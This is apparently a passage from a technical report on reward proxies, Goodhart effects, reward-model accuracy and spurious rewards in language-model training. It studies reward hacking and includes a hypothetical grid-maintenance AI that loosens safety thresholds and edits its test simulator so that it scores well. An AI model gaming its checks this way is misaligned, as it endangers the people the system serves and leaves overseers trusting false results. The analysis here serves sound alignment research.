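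These conditions concern where optimisation ends, not when the decline begins. John Wentworth's post *Constructing Goodhart* focuses on the starting point. It uses the story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines affects value only through the number of nails, so that number is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to install. It is a poor proxy for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould increases the number of nails but reduces their size.

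Wentworth argues that a causal network with random settings would probably show no Goodhart effect, at least at first. In a nail factory, a random mould is as likely to be too large as too small, and shrinking one that is too large improves both the number of nails and their size. Real factories have usually made the improvements that nobody objects to, so they sit near a *Pareto optimum*, where no quality can improve without another getting worse. Pushing for more nails must then harm something else, though the target may still rise for a while if the factory was making too few.

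The post reasons from the example and reports no simulations, but its conclusion fits the table above. Happiness rose without loss elsewhere until the resources ran out, and then the trade-offs began. A proxy that is safe for a badly run system can therefore be harmful for a well-run one. Good things tend to improve together in badly run systems, so a strong correlation in data from them is weak evidence about a system that has no slack left.

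### Changing the proxy along the way

If omitting attributes does no harm at first, a designer could switch proxies before the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the gain in the target per unit of resource spent on the attribute. In the recommender that starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so they are the right attributes to reward. Once all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and rewarding any pair at the expense of the others lowers the target.

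A proxy made of the most sensitive attributes provably improves the target within some neighbourhood of the current state, as long as the optimiser wastes nothing. Without that last assumption, the optimiser might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the plan with the best worst case is to switch it off at once. A stronger result also requires the optimiser to hold all omitted attributes constant and the designer to keep updating the proxy so that it covers the most and least sensitive attributes. If the target also has diminishing returns and costs rise suitably, this process converges on the best state.

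Neth objects that this remedy requires the designer to measure every attribute and its effect on the target, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. A less demanding rule is to stop optimizing whenever the target starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the target is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell when harm appears late or has other causes. The rule also depends on the AI system letting people switch it off.

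### Wrong weights and missing weights

A proxy may also cover everything and get the relative importance wrong. How much this costs can be calculated exactly for a household that divides a budget among several goods. Let fⱼ be the share it spends on good j and cⱼ the true importance of that good, with the cⱼ adding up to 1. Suppose that, at fixed prices, the target is

Σ cⱼ · log fⱼ

plus a constant. The best plan spends a share cⱼ on each good. An agent that works with mistaken weights ĉⱼ spends ĉⱼ instead, and the target falls by

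Σ cⱼ · log(cⱼ/ĉⱼ).

This is again the KL divergence, now between the true weights and the assumed ones. The table shows the loss for two goods whose true weights are equal. The last column gives the budget cut that would cause the same loss under the true weights.

| Assumed weights | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
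| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.76 | 94% |

Small errors do little harm because the loss grows with the square of the error. With many goods and independent errors of about 10 percent in each weight, the household again loses the equivalent of about half a percent of its budget. With errors of about a factor of two, it loses the equivalent of roughly a fifth of its budget. As an assumed weight approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

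The loss is unlimited because the logarithm makes going without any one good infinitely bad. If the target were instead ½ log(1 + 10f₁) + ½ log(1 + 10f₂), the household could manage without either good, and spending everything on the first would lose only 0.59. A designer who is unsure of the weights should therefore worry most about attributes that nothing else can replace, and a rough guess at their weight is much safer than leaving them out.

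### How many bits a proxy needs

Listing attributes and weights works only if the designer can name them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead measures a proxy by its *mutual information* with the target, the number of bits it carries about what the designer wants. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit. The proxies in the paper's model score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

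They worry about an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and optimises a fixed proxy. They compare its result with two baselines. The first is the best result of a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the target, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the result of a very capable agent that optimises a proxy unrelated to the target. They assume the second result is much worse, because such an agent would rearrange the world for arbitrary ends. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two baselines.

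Suppose target values lie between −1 and 1. To reach V on average, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) · [V · log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

bits. Here v is the average target value under the unrelated proxy plus half its standard deviation, and they take it to be near zero. The *attainability* p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest in this sense.

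The bracketed term grows with the information needed to identify one good outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer fixes the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be possible. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the environment will make only one group available. The agent will pick the top-ranked outcome in that group, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in nearly every group.

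With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Getting them from human comparisons would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons, more than 25,000 times as many as Gao and colleagues used to train their reward models. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes of data.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement is far larger, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The bracketed term in the formula grows only with the logarithm of 1/v, so with V = 0.5 it reaches a terabyte only if v is about 2^(−16 trillion). The formula is a lower limit, and a safe proxy may need far more information than that. But whether the requirement is impractical depends heavily on v and p, which nobody has measured.

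The result also makes the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Reward models, however, are useful because similar answers tend to have similar value. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. The formula is unchanged, except that p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in the group.

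They argue that grouping would hardly help, because similar outcomes are probably attainable in the same circumstances. If they always are, a group is no easier to reach than one of its members. But if a group has 1,000 members, each independently attainable one time in a million, the chance that at least one is attainable is about one in a thousand, and the information requirement falls by a factor of 1,000. The main open question about the bound is therefore how far a proxy can generalise.

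The argument also assumes that the target is independent of what the environment makes possible, so good outcomes are no easier to reach than bad ones, and that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the AI loosens the safety thresholds to reduce them, and it edits the simulator to pass the tests. Someone who noticed in time could correct the proxy, and Marklund and colleagues think continually updating it might solve the problem.

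Another option is to limit the optimiser. Goldilocks' Law is the proven result that a proxy with any positive number of bits, however few, can be useful if the optimisation pressure is low enough. The limited agent optimises the proxy under the usual KL penalty, with a reference policy that picks evenly among the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment or the target. Provided that some of these policies are sometimes truly better than others, some proxy within the bit limit, combined with a suitable penalty strength, improves on the uninformed baseline. The improvement may be tiny, though, and the proof covers only a suitably chosen proxy, which may not be the one a designer has.

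### Near misses

So far, poor proxies have at worst wasted resources that the target needed. Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that an almost correct objective could do more harm than an unrelated one. An AI that maximises paperclips has no particular reason to create beings that can suffer, whereas one that nearly shares human values might create enormous numbers of them and get something important wrong.

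Tomasik's simplest case is an AI with a perfect description of human values and one flipped sign, so it minimises what it should maximise. In a second case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong, so the minds it creates suffer from severe mental illness. The second error seems more realistic, and Tomasik expects it to produce much less suffering because the suffering is a side effect, not the goal.

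The flipped objective is close to the target only in that they differ by one symbol. Its correlation with the target is −1, so any measure based on correlation or angles would place it as far away as possible. Checking the proxy's scores on a few ordinary cases would expose the error. Tomasik mentions sanity checks and independent development teams as safeguards.

A near miss can also be close to the target by this report's measures. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a task with three states. The first is a waiting state, worth 0. At each step, an agent that tries to leave it has a small probability ε of reaching the second state, a stepping stone worth −1. There the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which is worth M and leads back to the waiting state. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

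When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy always moves on and averages 0.97 per step. Suppose a proxy matches the target except at the stepping stone, where it gives 5 instead of −1. Moving on then earns 1.03 per step on the proxy, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The proxy's best policy therefore stays there forever and averages −1 on the target, the worst result possible. Optimizing an unrelated proxy that rewarded only waiting would have averaged 0 on the target.

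The correlation between this proxy and the target is 0.998 when measured on the best policy's behaviour. With that policy as the reference, Laidlaw and colleagues' method would still reject the move to the stepping stone. The move gains 0.40 standard deviations on the proxy, but its penalty is 0.60 because the reference policy spends only one step in 102 there.

Such errors could arise naturally when a reward model learns from human choices. People often choose something for what it leads to. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may eat them for their health. A reward model that treats each choice as a sign of immediate enjoyment then rewards the means as if it were the end. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by what they lead to, a standard reward-learning method with unlimited data learns the long-run value of each situation instead of its reward.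 In the three-state task, using that value as the reward gives the worst policy whenever M is slightly above 1 and ε is small. The damage depends on two features of the task: the agent can reach the valuable state only rarely, and it can stay in the stepping stone indefinitely.

Whether near misses should change someone's plans depends partly on their values. Tomasik supposes that the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the suffering physically possible. If an AI given the goal of reducing suffering had more than a one-in-a-million chance of maximising it instead because of a flipped sign, then giving it that goal would increase expected suffering. Someone who wants to maximise something rare, such as happiness, has much less to lose from a flip and much more to gain from success. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and holds no firm view on whether near misses are worse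 overall than complete misses. An AI that shares most human values might avoid the worst forms of agony, while a paperclip maximiser might create them in simulations that serve its goal.

More work on alignment could therefore raise the risk of a near miss before lowering it, because a near miss requires some alignment work but perfect work would prevent it. Nobody knows where the risk peaks, so Tomasik favours research on avoiding near misses over simply doing more or less alignment research. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that avoiding a set of very bad outcomes is easier than achieving one highly specific good one, which is a reason to think such research could succeed.

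### Is value fragile?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the related argument that human value is fragile, because people value many things and losing just one could make the future worthless. For example, an AI with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single ideal experience forever. Yudkowsky's claim is about futures that contain almost nothing good, but a near miss may produce a future that is worse than nothing.

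The household example supports part of the claim that value is fragile. If nothing can replace an attribute, giving it no weight ruins the result, however accurate the other weights are. But in the same example, moderately wrong weights do little harm, so the claim is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of error.

Critics also point out that a flawed description of human values is most dangerous in a system that optimises it without limit and that nobody can correct. The thought experiment of an AI that maximises paperclips is a poor guide to small errors, since paperclips have almost nothing to do with what people value. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of honesty would probably behave much like an honest one until strong optimisation took it into unusual situations.

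Some values are also easier to satisfy than others. A person who mainly wants the future to be free of suffering might have little objection to a universe of paperclips if making them caused no suffering. And an AI with plenty of resources that cared even slightly about what people want could give them much of it while giving up little of its other goals. Defenders of the fragility claim can reply that an AI isn't guaranteed to care, and that a slightly wrong version of this concern would be another objective that comes close to the target but misses it.

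## When a less accurate reward trains a better policy

A proxy works only if the policy that maximizes it also does well on the target, and if the learner can reach that policy. How closely the proxy resembles the target is a poor guide to how easily the learner can get there. Training moves in small steps from the starting policy, and an inaccurate proxy sometimes makes those steps larger or directs them around an obstacle.

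### Surrogate losses

A spam filter should make as few mistakes as possible, but the number of mistakes is a poor guide for training. A small adjustment to the filter usually leaves the count unchanged, so nothing indicates which way to adjust it next. Developers therefore minimise a different quantity, called a *surrogate loss*. Let f be the filter's score for an email, with a positive score meaning spam, and let y be 1 for spam and −1 for anything else. A common surrogate is the hinge loss,

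max(0, 1 − y · f).

Suppose 70 percent of emails with a certain wording are spam. Any positive score labels them as spam and gives an error rate of 0.3, while any negative score gives 0.7. The average hinge loss is lowest at a score of 1, where it is 0.6, twice the error rate. Hinge loss also ranks some scores wrongly. A score of 3 gives the right decision but has a loss of 1.2, higher than the 1.04 for a score of −0.1, which gives the wrong decision. These errors do no harm, because the minimum is on the correct side of zero and the loss falls towards it from both sides.

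*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) derives a general relationship between the error rate and a surrogate loss. For the hinge loss, the error rate exceeds its minimum by no more than the average loss exceeds its own. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) calls a surrogate *calibrated* if whatever minimises it also minimises the true loss.

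The guarantee assumes that the learner can get close to the surrogate's minimum. Suppose a filter can only score an email by multiplying one feature x by a number a, and a positive score means spam. Nine spam emails have x = 1 and one legitimate email has x = 20. Any positive a classifies nine of the ten correctly. But the legitimate email's hinge loss grows so fast with a that the total loss is lowest at a = −0.05, which misclassifies all nine spam emails. A filter that could score the two kinds of email separately would get all ten right by minimizing the same loss.

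### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, make the learner part of the definition of a good reward. In their framework, the optimal reward is the R that maximises

E[target value of the learner's behaviour when it learns from R],

averaged over the environments that the learner might face. Their model is evolution, where the target is reproductive success and the rewards are whatever an animal finds satisfying. If a learner always found the best policy for its reward, no reward could beat the target itself. Limited learners are different. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found a whole range of rewards that outperformed the natural one even on simple problems. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, calls such learners "bounded agents".

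A less accurate reward can help an agent that plans only one step ahead. Suppose a robot can either eat each seed it finds, which is worth 1, or plant it. A seed planted in summer yields 5 later, and a seed planted in winter yields nothing. The robot finds half its seeds in each season. If it plans one step ahead using the target reward, it eats every seed and averages 1 per seed. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for planting, it plants every seed and averages 2.5, not counting the bonus.

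Without the bonus, a robot that plans a whole season ahead plants in summer, eats in winter and averages 3. With the bonus, it also plants in winter, and its average falls to 2.5. Any bonus large enough to change the short-sighted robot's behaviour (above 1) also leads the far-sighted robot to this worse policy. Unlike potential-based shaping, the bonus changes which policy is best, so it helps only while the robot's limits would lower its average more than the bonus does.

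### Reward models that barely separate the answers

Language models are limited learners too. Developers usually train them by *policy gradient*, which raises the probability of answers that score above average and lowers the rest. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each answer, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. During training, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

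π(y) · [score(y) − average score].

If the policy's likely answers all have almost the same score, each score is close to the average and the policy hardly changes. The average score rises at the rate Σ π(y)² · [score(y) − average score]², which cannot exceed the variance of the scores.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this quantity the *reward variance*: how much the scores vary across a policy's answers to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise either the proxy or the target by a given amount is at least proportional to

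(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum training time tenfold. The result applies to ordinary language models as well as the simple case above, but it assumes exact gradients, which real training only estimates from samples.

Ranking accuracy depends on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. If the reward model that scores only the ease of the prompt is given a tiny correction in the right direction for each answer, it ranks every pair correctly, but training on it is still extremely slow. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy in the simple case, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow. They also prove that training on an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it gives one good answer a far higher score than everything else, as Proxy Q does.

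To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a larger reward model, ArmoRM, as the target. They fitted five proxies to its preferences, using different mixtures of answers from Pythia and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the target's scores without changing their order. The table gives the properties of each reward after the researchers put them all on the same scale.

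| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% Pythia's answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% Pythia's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% Pythia's answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Fitted to UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Target, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
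| Target | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the target much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy even raised the target more than training on the target itself. After one pass, the gain in target value had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, including one designed to be accurate but slow to train with, and Razin and colleagues note that higher accuracy doesn't always predict a smaller gain.

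Accuracy mattered more as training went on, as the target value levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. Training on accurate rewards also tended to reach a given target value at a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy. In best-of-n, which uses no gradient, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

High variance alone is not a good enough reason to choose a reward model either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest rise in proxy score, but it was inaccurate, so the target did not rise to match. Which of the four reward models was best depended on the language model. Variance depends on which answers a policy already gives. A reward model that singles out one excellent answer trains a policy quickly if the policy sometimes gives that answer,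 and very slowly if it almost never does.

### Errors that harm, do nothing or help

Shang and colleagues apply the same kind of analysis to individual reward errors, some of which are harmless. If an answer's score is wrong but still below the policy's starting average, training will generally make that answer rarer, so the error usually does no harm unless the answer is the best one. Errors on answers that the starting policy almost never gives are also harmless for a while, because an answer's influence on training is proportional to its probability.

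The theorem behind this second claim covers only outputs that are very rare before training. For one unit of training time, an error of size 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, it requires a starting probability below about one in a million, and this limit shrinks exponentially as training time increases. Output E starts at 1 percent, far above the limit, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The best-known harmful error is scoring a poor answer above the best one, which invites reward hacking. A smaller overestimate can also do harm, even when the best answer still scores higher. If the policy often produces a poor answer that scores above average, it may settle on that answer for a long time before moving to the best one.

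This tendency toward second-best answers also explains how an error in the reward can help. In their simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a target value of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the best answer 1 percent of the time, the mediocre one 20 percent and each of 79 bad ones 1 percent. The average value is then −0.62. By the formula above, the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.28.

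The mediocre answer gains probability so fast that the best answer becomes less likely, despite having the highest score. By the time the policy gives the mediocre answer 90 percent of the time, the best answer's probability has dropped from 1 percent to about 0.14 percent. The bad answers also disappear, so nearly everything the policy produces has the same score. The reward variance then approaches zero, and training stalls.

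If the mediocre answer's score is instead −1, an error of 1.8, only the best answer scores above average, and its probability rises from the start. The table gives the average target value under each reward, calculated with exact gradients.

| Training time | Mediocre answer scored 0.8 | Mediocre answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| 10 | 0.59 | −0.63 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The inaccurate reward starts to produce the better policy at just under 60 units of time. A developer who stopped at 10 would have done far better with the accurate one. Shang and colleagues prove that the inaccurate reward's advantage in reaching a nearly perfect policy can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. But training with the inaccurate reward also takes longer when the best answer is rarer. In practice, training uses samples, and if they never include the best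 answer, a reward that scores every other answer as −1 provides no signal.

The similarity of the answers also matters. When the best and the mediocre answer share features, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and the mediocre answer need not cause a delay, but if their features conflict, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best answer.

### Partial credit

When a task has several requirements, designers can reward each one separately or reward only responses that meet them all. Shang and colleagues took ordinary prompts and added two instructions to each, such as to start the response with a verb. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with each of two rewards. One gave half a point for each instruction the response followed. The other gave one point for following both and nothing otherwise.

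When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. For some of these pairs, though, partial credit taught both instructions quickly even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work.

The target determines which of the two rewards is inaccurate. If only full compliance has value, as Shang and colleagues assume, partial credit is inaccurate and sometimes harmful. The all-or-nothing reward is inaccurate if the user values each instruction separately, though it sometimes helps anyway.

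### Alignment and signal strength

In *success conditioning*, a simple training method, the two requirements for a proxy appear as two factors in a formula. A developer collects many attempts, keeps the successful ones and trains the policy to imitate them. An action with success rate q then becomes q/v times as likely as before, where v is the average success rate.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. If the policy starts by choosing them equally often, one round of success conditioning raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, only 1 percent of the possible gain. The gain is small because the two actions succeed almost equally often, so the successful attempts contain nearly the same mix of actions as the full set.

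Often the developer selects attempts by a proxy criterion instead. Call the standard deviation of the success rates across actions, divided by their mean, the signal strength. Russo proves that, for a given situation,

(gain using the proxy)/(gain using the target) = (proxy's signal strength)/(target's signal strength) × correlation,

where both gains are in target value and the correlation is between the two sets of success rates, weighted by how often the current policy takes each action. A poorly correlated proxy can therefore do better than the target if its signal is strong enough. But if the correlation is negative, a stronger signal does more damage.

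The five outputs A to E illustrate both factors. Suppose all five are equally likely, and treat each rescaled score as a success rate. The average target value starts at 0.50.

| Criterion | Correlation with target | Relative signal strength | Gain in target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Proxy P | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Proxy Q | 0.68 | 2.71 | 0.50 |

Q gives nearly twice the gain of the target because it selects only A attempts. The target also selects many B and C attempts, which are good but not the best.

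Developers can strengthen a training signal by raising the reward required for success, but only up to a point. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions. One has an average reward of 0.9 and varies little. The other 99 average 0.5 and tend to give either very high or very low rewards. With a success threshold of 0.8, the good action succeeds about 92 percent of the time and a typical other action about 30 percent, so selection strongly favours the good action. With a threshold of 0.99, the good action succeeds only 1.5 percent of the time and a typical other action about 6 percent. Success is then negatively correlated with average reward, and training makes the policy worse.

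Russo also proves that the relative gain in whatever criterion the developer uses equals the chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies. A developer can therefore use how far the policy moves to judge the strength of a proxy's signal, but not the proxy's correlation with the target.

### Random rewards and better maths scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a case in which a reward trained a policy well without carrying any information about the target. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on problems with known answers. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They replaced it with progressively weaker substitutes and tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, where it had scored 49.4 percent before training.

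| Answers that earn the reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were ones the model often gave, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to correct and came from largely sound reasoning. That explanation does not apply to random rewards. The effect also did not carry over to most other models. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, generally did not improve with random or wrong rewards, or got worse.

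Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those without. Training on random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90 percent or more. The researchers got part of the gain without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

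It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen any habit. Good and bad answers are equally likely to earn one, so on average the rewards push the policy in no direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the training algorithm, GRPO, which caps how much the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) can grow in one update. With a cap of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which it never reaches because a probability cannot exceed 1. Rarer tokens do reach their limits, which biases training towards whatever the model already does.

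Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found support for this bias in a choice between two equally good options, where GRPO drifted towards the one the policy already preferred. Under random rewards, two algorithms that follow the true gradient left the Qwen model's maths scores flat, while GRPO raised them in one run and lowered them in another.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the explanation. In their runs with the same model, the cap affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. Scores often rose without the cap and could fall with it, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues reported. They argue that stronger models benefit because random rewards do less damage to them. If n of G answers are correct, the average loss of useful signal is

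n(G − n)/G.

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But correct rewards would provide a signal equal to the loss in each case, so random rewards remove all of it on average. The formula may explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised test questions. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, it completed none. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

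The correct reward in that experiment was itself a distortion of the target. The answers were long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so a right-or-wrong reward gave it too little signal to learn from. Wu and colleagues instead gave partial credit for close answers.

Memorisation does not explain everything. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards raised the score of a Llama version trained on another model's reasoning from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training broke down. This is not a clean counterexample, because they also report signs of memorised test questions in the models from which that version was derived. A smaller Qwen model gained little in their experiments, although it may have seen the test questions too. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by identifying network layers involved in the switch from reasoning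 to recall. *Mirage or Method?* finds that such effects depend on whether the model can already solve the task within several attempts.

Part of the gain may come from understated starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with standard evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers had understated how well the models did before training, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested properly. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better before training without the chat format that the usual test imposes, so much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to that format. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

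An improvement after training is weak evidence that the proxy was close to the target. Rewarding any answer in the requested format raised the score by 13.8 points, which would look like a success on its own, but random rewards raised it by 21.4. Rewarding correct answers raised it only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

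## How reward models are built and chosen

The experiments with random rewards used maths problems, where a program can check the final answer. A program can't check the answers to most requests people make to a language model, such as requests for advice, so developers use reward models instead. Developers usually have to choose among several reward models without training a policy on each.

### From comparisons to scores

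A reward model usually starts as a language model, which converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers and uses them to predict the next word. The developer replaces the prediction step with a weighted sum of the numbers, which gives the answer a single score.

Most developers link these scores to people's choices between two answers with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

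P(A beats B) = exp(score(A)) / [exp(score(A)) + exp(score(B))]

Training adjusts the weighted sum and the language model underneath it to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

log[1 + exp(score(y⁻) − score(y⁺))],

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Only the gap between the two scores matters. The last column of the table gives the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens, which is how hard training pushes the two scores apart.

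| score(y⁺) − score(y⁻) | Predicted chance that people prefer y⁺ | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training works hardest on pairs in the wrong order and almost ignores pairs that are already far apart.

If 73 percent of people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. If everyone prefers A, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the scores becomes. The gap therefore depends on how many people prefer A, not on how much better A is. Nearly everyone may reject an answer with an obvious typo, which produces a large gap. If a medical answer contains a dangerous error that only a doctor would notice, people may split evenly, which produces a gap close to zero.

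The formula also assumes that a single scale can represent everyone's preferences. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer A to B and 88 percent prefer B to C. The score gaps are then 1 and 2, for a total of 3, so the formula predicts that 95 percent prefer A to C. If only 80 percent do, no set of three scores fits all three comparisons.

People can disagree about which answer is better because they want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both answers were good but only one met a particular user's wishes. None of the 22 models tested picked the right answer more than 76 percent of the time in any subject area. Even that figure may overstate how well the models judge a user's wishes, because human raters also gave the rejected answers slightly lower marks for general quality. Adding the user's past questions to the input made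 general reward models less accurate. When another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia built a reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model, for one pass over 82,000 pairs of answers, about 46,000 of which people had labelled. The researchers also made pairs of their own by having a weaker model answer the prompt and a stronger one answer a slightly altered version of it. The stronger model's answer was the one to reject, because it was fluent but off-topic. They explain that the answers in each pair would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart. They also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work.

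A language model can also act as a reward model without a new final step. Its *implicit* score for an answer y is β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)], where β is a constant, π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss with this score. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit and ordinary reward models that shared the same data, loss and starting model. The implicit ones were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, because they depend more on the exact words. On maths and code, which were new to both kinds, the implicit ones did about as well or better.

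One suspected cause of the difference between implicit and ordinary reward models was that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The researchers tested this with a puzzle about finding a loop that visits every point of a network once. The implicit model told correct loops from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary model, but never produced a correct loop itself. An implicit model can therefore learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so the suspected cause cannot explain the difference.

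### Judges, rubrics and automatic checks

A *generative judge* is a language model that reads the candidate answers, writes out its reasons and then gives a verdict. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it can work through a calculation before deciding. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on picking the one right answer out of four. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, was right on 90 percent of the maths examples. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters and the highest overall score, was right on 78 percent. Skywork did better at rejecting off-topic answers, scoring 98 percent to Gemini's 81 percent. A judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first, so Ma and colleagues shuffled the order.

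A *rubric* lists the criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. In its simplest form the reward is

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k,

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. A rubric for medical advice might give three points for mentioning warning signs and one for suggesting rest. An answer that does both and then recommends a dangerous dose gets full marks unless some criterion covers the dose. Rubrics thus copy the parts of the target that somebody thought to write down, and they carry the same risk as any proxy that leaves out an attribute.

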